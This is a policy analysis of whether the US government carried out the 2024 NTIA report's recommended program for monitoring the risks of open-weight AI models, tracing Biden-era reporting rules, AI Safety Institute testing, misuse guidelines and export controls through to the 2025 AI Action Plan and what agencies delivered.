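# Whether the US built the open-weight monitoring program recommended by the 2024 NTIA report

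## What the 2024 NTIA report asked the government to build

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) is an agency of the US Commerce Department that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. In July 2024 it published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report on AI models that anyone can download, run and modify. It advised the government not to restrict such models for the time being, but to gather evidence about their risks, compare that evidence with thresholds chosen in advance, and be ready to act. NTIA's case for not restricting the models relied heavily on this monitoring.

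### Open and closed weights

An AI model uses a very long series of numbers, called weights or parameters, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers set the weights by training the model on many examples, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and gives users access through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send inputs and receive outputs. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for download. By 2024, Meta, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral AI had all released open-weight models, though not always their most advanced ones.

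As NTIA explained, once a model's weights are published, users can customize it for far less than it costs to train a new one, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. A hostile user can fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards. Users can also run the model on their own machines, which lets a hospital use it without sending patient records to a software company but makes misuse harder to detect. People can also get around the safeguards of closed-weight models by "jailbreaking" them with cleverly worded prompts, but the developers of those models can inspect what users send and cut off an abuser.

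Once a model's weights are published, nobody can take them back. Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, can delete a file but not the copies people have already made. Mistral released one model, Mixtral 8x7B, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. Even partial release tends to become full release. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, cited Meta's LLaMA 1 of March 2023 as evidence that developers struggle to enforce limits on who may have the weights. Restrictions on weights are therefore most effective for models that nobody has published yet.

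### The commission and the comments

President Biden ordered the study in Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, which is no longer in force. Section 4.6 assigned it to the Commerce Department, working through NTIA and consulting the State Department. The study covered "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and escaping human control through deception. Models met the definition even if they had safeguards against these uses.

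In February 2024, NTIA published questions for public comment in the Federal Register (2024), under the title *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*. Several were related to the program it would later recommend. NTIA asked whether anyone could estimate the time between the deployment of a closed-weight model and that of an open-weight model with similar performance. It asked which kinds of entities should lead which parts of governance, and what role the US government should have in setting metrics for risk. It also asked whether training computation, for which the order had set a cutoff of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, would remain a useful threshold. Comments were due by March 27. NTIA received 332 comments and also held two public events.

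### Marginal risk

Most commenters agreed with NTIA's choice to assess open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk a published model adds beyond what closed-weight models and other technologies already make possible. For example, a model that gives a would-be poisoner a recipe adds no marginal risk if a search engine gives the same recipe. NTIA took one formulation of marginal risk from Kapoor and colleagues, who had also set out how to apply it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, lists their six steps. An analyst specifies the threat, establishes how large the risk is without open models, establishes how good the defenses are without them, presents evidence of the risk that releasing the weights adds, assesses how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

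NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- It is larger for models with published weights than for comparable models without them.
- It is larger for dual-use foundation models than for smaller AI models or for technologies other than AI.
- It comes from future models, over and above those whose weights are already public.

The last condition is there because nobody can recall released weights. It also makes the evidence hard to get, since researchers mostly study models that are already available.

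The evidence available in 2024 supported few firm conclusions about marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse and found that most past studies had not clearly assessed it. NTIA judged that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with weapons of mass destruction than the internet did. It was unsure about cyberattacks, because free attack tools such as Metasploit already circulated and hackers might not bother to switch from them. Its clearest finding was that open models had increased the marginal risk from AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, because they let people produce such images cheaply and in enormous volume. Yet the models responsible were small. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that NTIA cited, has 860 million parameters, so a restriction on dual-use foundation models as the order defined them would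 not have covered the models causing the harm for which the evidence was strongest.

Comparing each new model with those already available can miss a gradual rise in total danger, because a series of slightly more capable releases can add up without any single one looking serious. NTIA raised a related concern when it cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) found that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with those already available. It also argued that a comparison made at release cannot determine how much harm will follow, partly because fine-tuning can later weaken a model's protections.

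### Why NTIA chose to monitor

NTIA considered whether the government should restrict the publication of model weights, monitor open-weight models and build the capacity to respond, or accept openness and perhaps subsidize it.

NTIA argued that restricting open weights would hamper outside research, including safety research, and might push investment and talent abroad. A ban would also cut off evidence about the models in dispute, and the risks would persist if other countries capable of building such models did not adopt similar restrictions. Some commenters also thought that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for software code. A hands-off policy, on the other hand, would limit the government's ability to understand a developing risk or prepare for it, and a future open model might put a new biological or cyber threat within reach of foreign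 states and amateurs. NTIA therefore found the evidence insufficient to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be. Alan Davidson, the head of NTIA, told Axios (2024) on the day of publication that nobody could yet measure the marginal risk of open systems very precisely, which was why the agency had adopted a "monitor, but not mandate" approach.

One objection to this approach is that releasing weights is irreversible, so proof of harm would come too late to be of use. NTIA largely conceded this, writing that unless research and monitoring changed, evidence that would justify restricting weights might emerge only after developers had released the models. Its answer was that closed-weight models have generally acquired new capabilities first, so the government can monitor the best closed models to forecast what open ones will do later. NTIA called this lag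 the "policymaking runway."

The argument for waiting holds only if the lag between closed and open models is longer than the government needs to notice a dangerous capability in a closed-weight model, settle on a response and put it into force. NTIA did not state this condition. It expected open models to match closed ones "within months or years", a wide range given how much the argument depends on the lag. An agency with a plan and the legal power to carry it out might respond in a few months, but a Congress starting from nothing almost certainly would not. This is why the absence of a monitoring program would weaken the case against restriction, and why "monitor, but not mandate" differs from leaving the models alone.

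### The eight elements

NTIA arranged its program in three steps (collect evidence, evaluate it, and act on the evaluations) with nine lettered items under them. Combining the two items on research into one element and the two on intervention into another leaves seven elements. Choosing which models to test before release is a separate task within NTIA's item on audits, so it counts as an eighth.

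Four belong to the collection of evidence:

1. Audits and transparency. The government should standardize methods of testing and auditing, and should encourage audits of certain closed-weight models, or require them where it has the authority. NTIA cared most about closed models that are ahead of the best open ones, because they serve as the forecast. It mentioned that the US AI Safety Institute, a new body at the standards agency NIST, planned to test leading models before and after deployment, and it wanted independent researchers to have access too.

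2. Criteria for testing before publication. The government should define which dual-use foundation models ought to undergo tests before their developers publish the weights, and should make the results public as far as possible. NTIA did not say who would run the tests or what a developer would have to do after a bad result.

3. Research inside and outside government. NTIA wanted federal agencies to study biological, chemical and cyber risks and human deception, along with effects on privacy and behavior. It pointed to a Department of Energy plan to use the department's supercomputers for this kind of work. Outside researchers should get grants or computing time.

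4. A portfolio of risks. For each risk, including unlikely ones, the government should keep one or more leading indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a set of possible responses. An indicator can be technical, such as the ability of AI agents to manipulate their surroundings, or social, such as how widely people have adopted a system or how easily they can buy a dangerous ingredient.

Three concern the evaluation of that evidence:

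5. Measurement of the lag. The government should track how long open-weight models take to match the capabilities of leading closed ones, for example by comparing their performance on complex tasks over time. It should also record the limitations that persist in open models and what is known about their training data.

6. Benchmarks and definitions for action. Officials need to know which models deserve scrutiny, and simple size limits go out of date. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, fell below the executive order's cutoff and still beat the older Llama 2 70B, which met it, on a number of benchmarks. NTIA listed ten factors to consider, among them training data, versatility, the number of people a model affects, and tested performance on particular tasks.

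7. Cross-disciplinary staff. Technical specialists would follow what the models can do. NTIA also wanted social scientists, lawyers versed in privacy, copyright and free speech, and policy analysts, and it stressed cooperation between agencies.

The last is the capacity to act:

8. Readiness to restrict access or to mitigate the risk otherwise. Restrictions could run from a complete ban on distributing a model, through a rule that the public may use it only on the developer's servers, to duties on platforms that host weights. NTIA thought such measures would burden the open-weight ecosystem and "should require significant evidence of risk". Often a better remedy would lie elsewhere, in controls on physical materials, for example, or stronger filters against fraudulent email. Officials should consider intervening once an indicator crosses its threshold and the marginal risks substantially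 outweigh the marginal benefits.

NTIA also recommended promoting openness through research, subsidies and diplomacy. Those proposals accompany the monitoring program and are not part of it.

### How an indicator leads to a response

The design centers on the portfolio of risks, and NTIA works through one of them in an appendix. The risk is that AI models could enable more people to make a weapon, raising the chance that someone inside the country makes one. Two indicators track this risk. The first is how much expertise a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help, on a scale from a doctorate to no special training. The second is where that person can get the materials, on a scale from a heavily regulated specialty supplier to a local shop. Evaluators would measure these indicators by red-teaming the most advanced open and closed models (trying to get dangerous help out of them),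 and subject experts would judge how useful the help was.

The two readings together determine a cell in a grid, which lists the responses an agency should consider. "Weights" means restricting both open weights and access to closed models, for specific classes of model. "Materials" means restricting access to the ingredients, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on customers who fine-tune closed models with, for example, biological data.

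| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or internet | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights or materials | Materials |
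| Specialty supplier, light regulation | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | Weights | Weights | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Suppose a weapon needs ingredients that only heavily regulated suppliers sell, and testers find that the best available model would let someone with a master's degree make it. Under the grid, the government does nothing. A year later, a new model would let a hobbyist with a bachelor's degree make the weapon. The expertise indicator moves one column and crosses a threshold, and the only response left is to restrict models, presumably because the law already controls the materials as tightly as the scale allows. If the new model is closed, the government has the length of the lag to keep comparable weights from being released, but if it is open, the response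 comes too late for that model.

A government can also move a case up or down the grid without regulating AI. If a person with a doctorate could make the weapon from unregulated specialty supplies, the suggested response is to restrict materials, and a light measure such as tracking purchases moves the case into a "do nothing" cell. Even so, restricting models is an option in eleven of the sixteen cells.

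NTIA offered this to illustrate how decisions might work, not to propose actual thresholds. Experts in each field would have to write the real cases, and agencies already watching AI risks in their own domains should make the final decisions there. The responsible agency could also decline to recommend any option in the cell. Still, the example makes the request fairly concrete. Someone has to choose the scales, repeat the measurements whenever models improve, and decide in advance at what point the government should act.

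### What NTIA left unassigned

NTIA did not say who should run the program. Nearly every recommendation has "the federal government" or "the U.S. government" as its subject, and the appendix refers only to the agency responsible for the scenario. The report cites work already planned by the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy as useful examples, but it does not give either of them a mandate to run any part of the program. This is a little surprising, since NTIA had asked the public who should lead.

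NTIA also set no budget and gave no cost estimate, though it named cost to the government as a major drawback of monitoring and warned that a badly run program could drain public money without doing much about the risks. It set no deadline for any part of the program and no date for reviewing its advice. NTIA suggested that existing statutes, such as the Export Administration Act, might provide legal authority for restrictions, or that Congress might act, but said it had not considered such questions "in detail".

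Part of the explanation is that NTIA advises the president and has no power to give other departments orders or money. When Axios asked whether the monitoring would rest on the reporting duties in Biden's executive order, Davidson replied that the report contained no requirements. He said much of the data should soon exist through the work of the AI Safety Institute, and that requirements might prove necessary later. His next steps were to explain the report to interested parties, talk to foreign partners and brief Congress.

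The program could not simply grow out of what agencies already did. NTIA wrote that the government could not yet track many of the risks that foundation models create or respond to them well, and it described building that capacity as a significant part of its recommendation.

In the fact sheet that accompanied the report, NTIA (2024) called for "an ongoing program", so an element counts as built only if an identifiable body does the work continuously. The work must also cover open-weight models. A single study does not count, and neither does a plan or an instruction that no office has carried out. An office that audits closed-weight models counts only if it also tests open ones or uses its results to judge what open ones will soon be able to do. For the eighth element, continuous work means keeping a plan and the legal authority to restrict models in place, since a government could be fully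 prepared and never need to restrict anything. This test is strict and may undercount work that agencies keep secret, but NTIA wanted thresholds that policymakers could consult before a dangerous model appeared, and a one-time effort would leave them with results from models that developers had since surpassed.

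## Work begun before January 2025 and what was revoked

When NTIA published its report on July 30, 2024, other parts of the Commerce Department were already gathering some of the evidence NTIA wanted. Over the next six months, the department proposed requiring AI developers to report regularly, arranged to test two companies' models before release, rewrote its guidance on misuse, and put export controls on some model weights. Nearly all of this work concerned closed-weight models. The proposed reporting requirement depended on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025.

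### Reports from developers

Section 4.2(a) of *Executive Order 14110* (2024) required the Secretary of Commerce to make companies developing potential dual-use foundation models report to the government "on an ongoing basis". The reports covered current and planned training runs, who owned and held the model weights, how companies protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests. The order did not require companies to run these tests, but until NIST issued guidance on them, companies had to include any results they had on four dangers: help with biological weapons for non-state actors, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

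On January 26, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that administers export controls and surveys defense industries, sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as building or planning such models. BIS called the survey a pilot in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), which announced a proposed rule to make the reports routine. Under the proposal, published in the Federal Register on September 11, 2024, companies would notify BIS every quarter of any large training run planned for the next six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that dropped below the threshold would still have to file seven more quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed.

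BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether industry can support national defense, and it justified the rule on those grounds. BIS argued that makers of aircraft and missile launchers were starting to use AI, so the government needed to know which models were reliable enough for military products and whether it should stimulate the development of others. BIS also wanted to prepare for hostile states and non-state actors using the models, which is much closer to NTIA's concern, but it gave this as the last of several reasons.

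The proposal treated open and closed models alike, so an American company planning to publish a large model's weights would have had to report like any other. The six-month forecast would have been especially useful for open models, since officials would have heard about them before their weights were released. But the rule would have covered few open-weight developers, perhaps none. It applied to training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a threshold that BIS said exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above its thresholds for models and computing clusters. The rule also covered only US persons, which excluded foreign developers such as Mistral.

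The reporting duty mainly served the first of NTIA's eight elements, audits and transparency. It was the only instrument of the period that compelled developers to disclose their test results, although BIS had to keep them confidential. It also contributed a little to the sixth element, benchmarks and definitions, because the order required Commerce to update the technical conditions for reporting regularly. But those conditions were measures of size, which NTIA had warned would go out of date. In its proposal, BIS raised the networking speed that defined a large cluster but kept the same cutoff for models. The order had set a cutoff a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which was the closest it came to tying a threshold to a specific risk. BIS deferred those models to a separate survey.

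### Tests by agreement

On August 29, 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to each company's major new models before and after public release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described the agreements as the first of their kind. The institute would study how to measure the models' capabilities and risks and, with its British counterpart, suggest safety improvements. The agreements were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, so the companies could stop providing access at any time.

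NTIA had hoped these tests would help the government predict what open-weight models would be able to do. Both companies kept the weights of their leading models private, and those models were capable enough to indicate what open models might later do. But a forecast also requires estimating when an open model will match a closed model's result, and NIST did not mention that step when it announced the agreements. The agreements therefore provided inputs for the first element and for the fifth, measuring the lag between closed and open models, but completed neither.

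NIST's announcement also included no company that published the weights of its leading models. Access before release would arguably have been most useful for such a company's models, since nobody can recall published weights after a bad test result.

In November 2024 the institute began chairing an interagency group, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists initial members from the National Institutes of Health and the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, including the National Security Agency and ten Energy Department laboratories. They were to develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks together and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises in fields such as nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber security.

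The taskforce was the closest match in this period to NTIA's third element, research, at least within government. Executive Order 14110 had already directed the Department of Energy to build tools for evaluating whether AI could produce nuclear, biological or chemical hazards, and for assessing "near-term extrapolations" of what AI systems could do. A taskforce that combined the department's laboratories with the institute's access to models could have used such tools on the newest models. It also partly met the seventh element, cross-disciplinary staff, because agencies with classified knowledge of weapons would work with professional model testers. But NTIA had also wanted economists, privacy lawyers and free-speech scholars, and the taskforce's remit was national security. The taskforce's announcement covered "advanced AI models" in general and set no separate task for open ones.

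### Guidance on misuse

The fullest treatment of open weights came in NIST AI 800-1, a set of voluntary guidelines for developers on keeping people from misusing dual-use foundation models. According to NIST's announcement, the AI Safety Institute released the first draft in July 2024. The institute asked commenters how the guidelines could better reflect the different ways developers release models. TechFreedom (2024), a technology policy think tank, discussed that question alongside NTIA's finding that the evidence did not settle whether restrictions on open weights were warranted. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the software trade association SIIA, objected that treating all models alike could produce blanket recommendations that did not suit every system. They proposed a marginal-risk framework to distinguish widely open models from more controlled ones.

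The institute made several concessions to them in a second draft, published on January 15, 2025. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* listed clearer use of marginal risk and changes for open-model developers among the main revisions. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI, said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's new draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), suggested that developers considering publishing a model's weights first offer the model through an API to learn what effects it had. The institute warned that once the weights are widely available, the options for rolling the model back are "severely limited". It suggested training methods that make safeguards harder to remove by fine-tuning, and asked developers to work with hosting sites against altered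 versions meant for misuse. It also advised red teams to determine how much access an attacker would need to do harm, from an API to the model's parameters. This test bears directly on marginal risk because if an attacker succeeds only with the weights, the danger comes from publishing them.

Two long appendices came close to the portfolio of risks NTIA had wanted for its fourth element. For chemical and biological weapons, the institute sorted potential attackers by expertise, from organized groups to a lone actor with little training, and considered how a model might help them overcome technical barriers and shortages of material. NTIA's worked example used much the same quantities. A table listed seven categories of capability, each with tasks an evaluator could measure. The tasks for laboratory assistance, for example, included writing step-by-step instructions and troubleshooting an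 experiment from images. The institute labeled each category according to how far legitimate uses outweighed harmful ones.

In the cyber appendix, the institute showed how to estimate an increase in risk. If a model automates work that takes up 20% of an attacker's time on each operation, an attack that took 100 hours now takes 80, so the attacker can make 1.25 times as many attempts. If harm rises in proportion to attempts, the model raises harm 25% above the baseline. The institute cautioned that harm would rarely rise in proportion. Additional targets may be harder to break into, which would lower the estimate, or faster attacks may attract new attackers, which would raise it.

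Neither appendix gave a cutoff. The biological table did not include a performance level at which a model would become concerning, and the cyber example left open whether a 25 percent increase in harm was too much. The institute left each developer to decide according to its own risk tolerance. That is defensible in voluntary guidance for companies, but NTIA had wanted the government to set its own thresholds.

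The institute's suggested responses also suited closed models better than open ones. For the more dangerous biological capabilities, it proposed checking users' identities and institutional affiliations, monitoring their activity, and restricting access for all but a few. Developers can't do any of this once they have published the weights. They can still filter dangerous material out of the training data, but the institute acknowledged that someone with the weights could fine-tune the model on the missing data.

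AI 800-1 was nonetheless the most substantial contribution of these months to standard methods of testing, which were part of the first element. It also recommended a method that would have suited the fifth element: developers should forecast a new model's capabilities from "proxy models", which are deployed models of similar ability, and estimate how misleading the comparison might be. A government office could have used the same method to forecast the capabilities of open models from closed ones, but the institute did not assign that work to anyone.

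### Export controls that stopped at publication

The one attempt to restrict weights came in the last week of the Biden administration. On January 15, 2025, BIS issued an interim rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which mostly concerned advanced chips but also placed a new control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". A company would need a license to send such weights to any other country if the model had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and BIS would presume that it should refuse the license, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The control also covered some closed-weight models made abroad with chips based on American technology.

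The rule did not cover published weights. A company would have needed permission to send a large closed model's weights to one customer in another country, but not to post the same weights publicly. This exemption had some justification, since NTIA had just found too little evidence to restrict publication, and controlling private transfers can protect national security even before the government decides what to do about open weights. But the rule gave officials no evidence about open-weight models and no power over them.

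It is relevant to the program's eighth element, readiness to act. NTIA had suggested, without examining the question, that export law might provide the authority to restrict open weights. BIS had now written a control category for model weights (4E091 on its list), with a technical definition and a licensing policy. Officials who later wanted to cover some open models could have started from that text, though they would still have faced the First Amendment questions that NTIA's commenters raised.

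None of these instruments set an indicator or threshold for open-weight models in NTIA's sense. The reporting duty and the export rule both used a figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations to determine who had to file a report or apply for a license. Nobody had proposed that the government reconsider its open-weight policy when a model crossed that figure. The tasks in AI 800-1 could have become indicators if an agency had adopted them, measured them repeatedly and attached a number to each.

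### What ended and what continued

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This ended the instructions to collect reports from developers and to keep the reporting conditions up to date. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, listed the proposed rule as not final in a mid-November copy of its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and no final version appears to have followed. The January 2024 survey thus remained a single round of questions, short of the continuous work that NTIA recommended. The government still had the legal power to ask such questions under the Defense Production Act, which did not depend on the order.

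The AI 800-1 guidelines stalled, but no one has formally canceled them, at least in public. The institute had based them partly on the revoked order and partly on a 2020 statute and a National Security Memorandum that Biden signed in October 2024. NIST kept the second comment period open until March 15, 2025, well after the revocation, and still presents the text as a draft on its page.

The export rule lasted a little longer, until the Commerce Department withdrew it in May 2025. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS put the rule into effect immediately but gave companies until May 15, 2025, to meet most of its requirements. The withdrawal did not directly affect open-weight models, because the rule had never covered them. But it removed a legal category for model weights that the government might later have widened, and with it most of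 the little progress the government had made on the eighth element.

The testing agreements and the taskforce survived because neither needed the revoked order. The agreements depended on the companies' consent, and the institute had set up the taskforce under the October 2024 memorandum. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reported that the institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had recently helped both companies find security flaws in their systems. The taskforce grew to include more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to a note NIST added to its original announcement. The government therefore kept its testers, their access to the leading closed models and the legal power to demand reports, but dropped the order to use that power on AI developers.

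## How the 2025 AI Action Plan redistributed the work

The Trump administration kept the government's AI testers but changed their instructions. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still part of NIST. On July 23, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which endorsed open-weight models and gave CAISI the lead in testing advanced AI for national security risks. The plan assigned NTIA, which had designed the monitoring program, to help smaller businesses adopt open-weight models.

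### CAISI's new mandate

Lutnick presented the change as a break with the Biden years. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The complaint doesn't fit the institute well, since its guidelines and testing agreements were voluntary.

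Much of the work Lutnick assigned to CAISI was also familiar. The center would sign voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security, and develop test methods with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called this the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard, saw the emphasis shift from safety to secure innovation. Both descriptions seem right. The new tasks were to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign systems, and oppose foreign rules that burden American technology.

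Lutnick also told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." NTIA had also wanted indicators for unlikely risks. A tester with little money has good reason to start with the risks it can measure, but the instruction left nobody in charge of the rest. None of CAISI's six tasks mentioned open-weight models.

### The administration's case for open models

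The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) starts from the premise that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the most economically and militarily, and concludes that the government's main job is to let private companies move quickly. Its signatories were Michael Kratsios (the president's science adviser), David Sacks (his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency) and Marco Rubio (his national security adviser). They argued that Biden's executive order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" and that AI was too important to "smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". They also quoted Vice President Vance's warning that onerous rules would protect established companies from competition.

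In the AI Action Plan, the White House gave specific reasons for favoring open models. It said that startups can build on them without depending on a closed provider, that businesses and government offices can use them on sensitive data they could not send to a vendor, and that academics often need a model's weights and training data to run rigorous experiments. NTIA had described similar benefits in 2024. The White House added that open models could become global standards in parts of business and research, which gives them "geostrategic value". It concluded that America should therefore have leading open models "founded on American values".

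NTIA had asked how much danger an American open-weight model adds to the world. With this last argument, the White House was also asking whose models the world would use if the US held back its own. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) described the support for open models as unexpected, because some administration officials worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the US shared.

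This is a fairly strong argument against restricting American models, and NTIA had accepted part of it when it warned that a ban could push investment and talent abroad. It is not a reason to stop monitoring, however, because a government can promote open models and measure their risks at the same time. The White House did not claim otherwise. It wrote that the country must "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI" and devoted a section of the plan to national security testing. But neither the section on open models nor the one on testing covers the other topic.

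The plan also has no threshold at which the government would reconsider its support. The White House called the decision to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer" and named no circumstances in which that would change, though it did not rule out intervening. The plan comes closest to linking evidence to action when it suggests that regulators should, over time, explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. The law firm Steptoe read this as a hint that test results might lead to regulation under existing regimes. Individual regulators could pursue that possibility, but it is much less than the advance commitments NTIA had in mind.

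### The plan and the eight elements

The table sets each of NTIA's elements beside the nearest proposal in the plan.

| Element | Nearest proposal in the Action Plan | What the proposal lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Audits and transparency | CAISI tests advanced models in partnership with their developers | Use of the results to forecast open-weight models |
| 2. Criteria for testing before publication | None | The whole element |
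| 3. Research | Testbeds, shared computing for academics, and a Defense Department program on understanding and controlling AI | Work directed at open-weight risks |
| 4. Portfolio of risks | A general call to monitor emerging risks | Indicators, thresholds and planned responses |
| 5. Measurement of the lag | Comparison of American and adversary systems | Comparison of closed and open models |
| 6. Benchmarks and definitions for action | National security tests that agencies keep up to date | A result that would trigger action |
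| 7. Cross-disciplinary staff | Recruitment of leading AI researchers | Social scientists, privacy lawyers and free-speech specialists |
| 8. Readiness to restrict or mitigate | Screening of DNA orders and plans for responding to AI incidents | A plan or legal authority to restrict weights |

The plan came closer to the fifth element than the table suggests. The White House reasoned that because America leads in AI, the risks of its best models are "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess" soon. NTIA had made the same inference about closed and open models. Leading Chinese developers publish their weights much more often than leading American ones do, so measuring how far China trails the US will often also show how far open models trail closed ones. But a comparison with China would miss a powerful open-weight model from an American company and would count a closed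 Chinese model.

The plan's biosecurity proposals match part of the eighth element more closely than anything in its section on open models does. NTIA's worked example included controls on a weapon's ingredients, and the White House proposed similar controls for synthetic DNA. Institutions with federal research funding would have to use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and suppliers would get a way to share data about suspicious customers. These controls work equally well whether a would-be attacker uses an open or a closed model.

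The Wilson Center's 2026 audit, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, found no new government-wide screening requirement with the enforcement mechanisms the White House wanted, and no system for sharing data. A 2024 screening framework still applies to federally funded life-science research, and it relies on suppliers to attest that they comply.

### What the agencies delivered

In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, written when the plan came out, Bullock (2025) praised its section on national security testing but wrote that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. The Wilson Center checked the plan's 103 recommendations against the public record as of August 27, 2026. It counted seven as complete, 54 partly implemented and nine in progress, and could not verify the other 33.

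These figures are generous because a recommendation counted as complete if an agency had produced the required administrative output. Most of the evidence consisted of outputs such as guidance, requests for information, task forces and program announcements. The Wilson Center found much less evidence of results, such as trained workers or better procurement. But the figures may also omit work that agencies did in secret, so a recommendation that could not be verified was not necessarily abandoned.

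The White House asked NTIA to convene stakeholders to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open-source and open-weight models. NTIA's 2024 report had also recommended promoting open models, but in the plan this was the agency's only task concerning them. The White House did not ask NTIA to update its findings on risk or follow up on its earlier advice.

It is unclear whether NTIA did any further work on open-weight risk. The Wilson Center's account of the plan's first year does not mention the agency, even in connection with its new task. This omission is weak evidence of inactivity, since the account describes only some of the 103 recommendations individually.

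The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Kratsios directs, was to lead a new national research strategy for AI and help coordinate several other parts of the plan. Its budget for this work is small, at $8 million in both 2025 and 2026, with the same amount requested for 2027 (House Science Committee, 2026). In September 2025, OSTP asked the public which federal regulations were hindering AI, as the plan required. In testimony to Congress in January 2026, Kratsios reduced the plan to three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy and exporting American technology.

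OSTP then left open models out of one of its main documents, the national security technology strategy it published in August 2026. The strategy named 15 critical areas. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the strategy listed 12 subfields of AI and autonomy without including open-weight AI, and that its 24 pages did not mention open weights or open-source software. The omission does not prove a change in policy, because OSTP cautioned that its lists were not comprehensive and still owed a separate plan on AI. But the document did not visibly prioritize either promoting open models or studying their risks.

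Federal support for open models produced its clearest results at the National Science Foundation. The foundation runs the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power, models and data from government and industry. According to the Wilson Center, the resource had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, with contributions from 13 federal agencies and 28 private organizations. *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) describes the operations center that the foundation launched in September 2026 to widen access further. The foundation also funds open models directly. In August 2025, it and the chipmaker Nvidia announced $152 million for a project at the Allen Institute for AI to build open models for scientists.

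The White House put its proposals for academic computing in the plan's section on open models. In the same section, it proposed a financial market where startups and universities could buy large amounts of computing power without long contracts. The Wilson Center found no federal market of that kind.

The foundation's work overlaps with NTIA's third element, research, but has a different purpose. Researchers can use the shared computers to study the dangers of open models, but the plan did not call for this. Money for other research may also become scarcer. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that Kratsios expected overall federal research funding to fall in 2027 despite the new money for AI.

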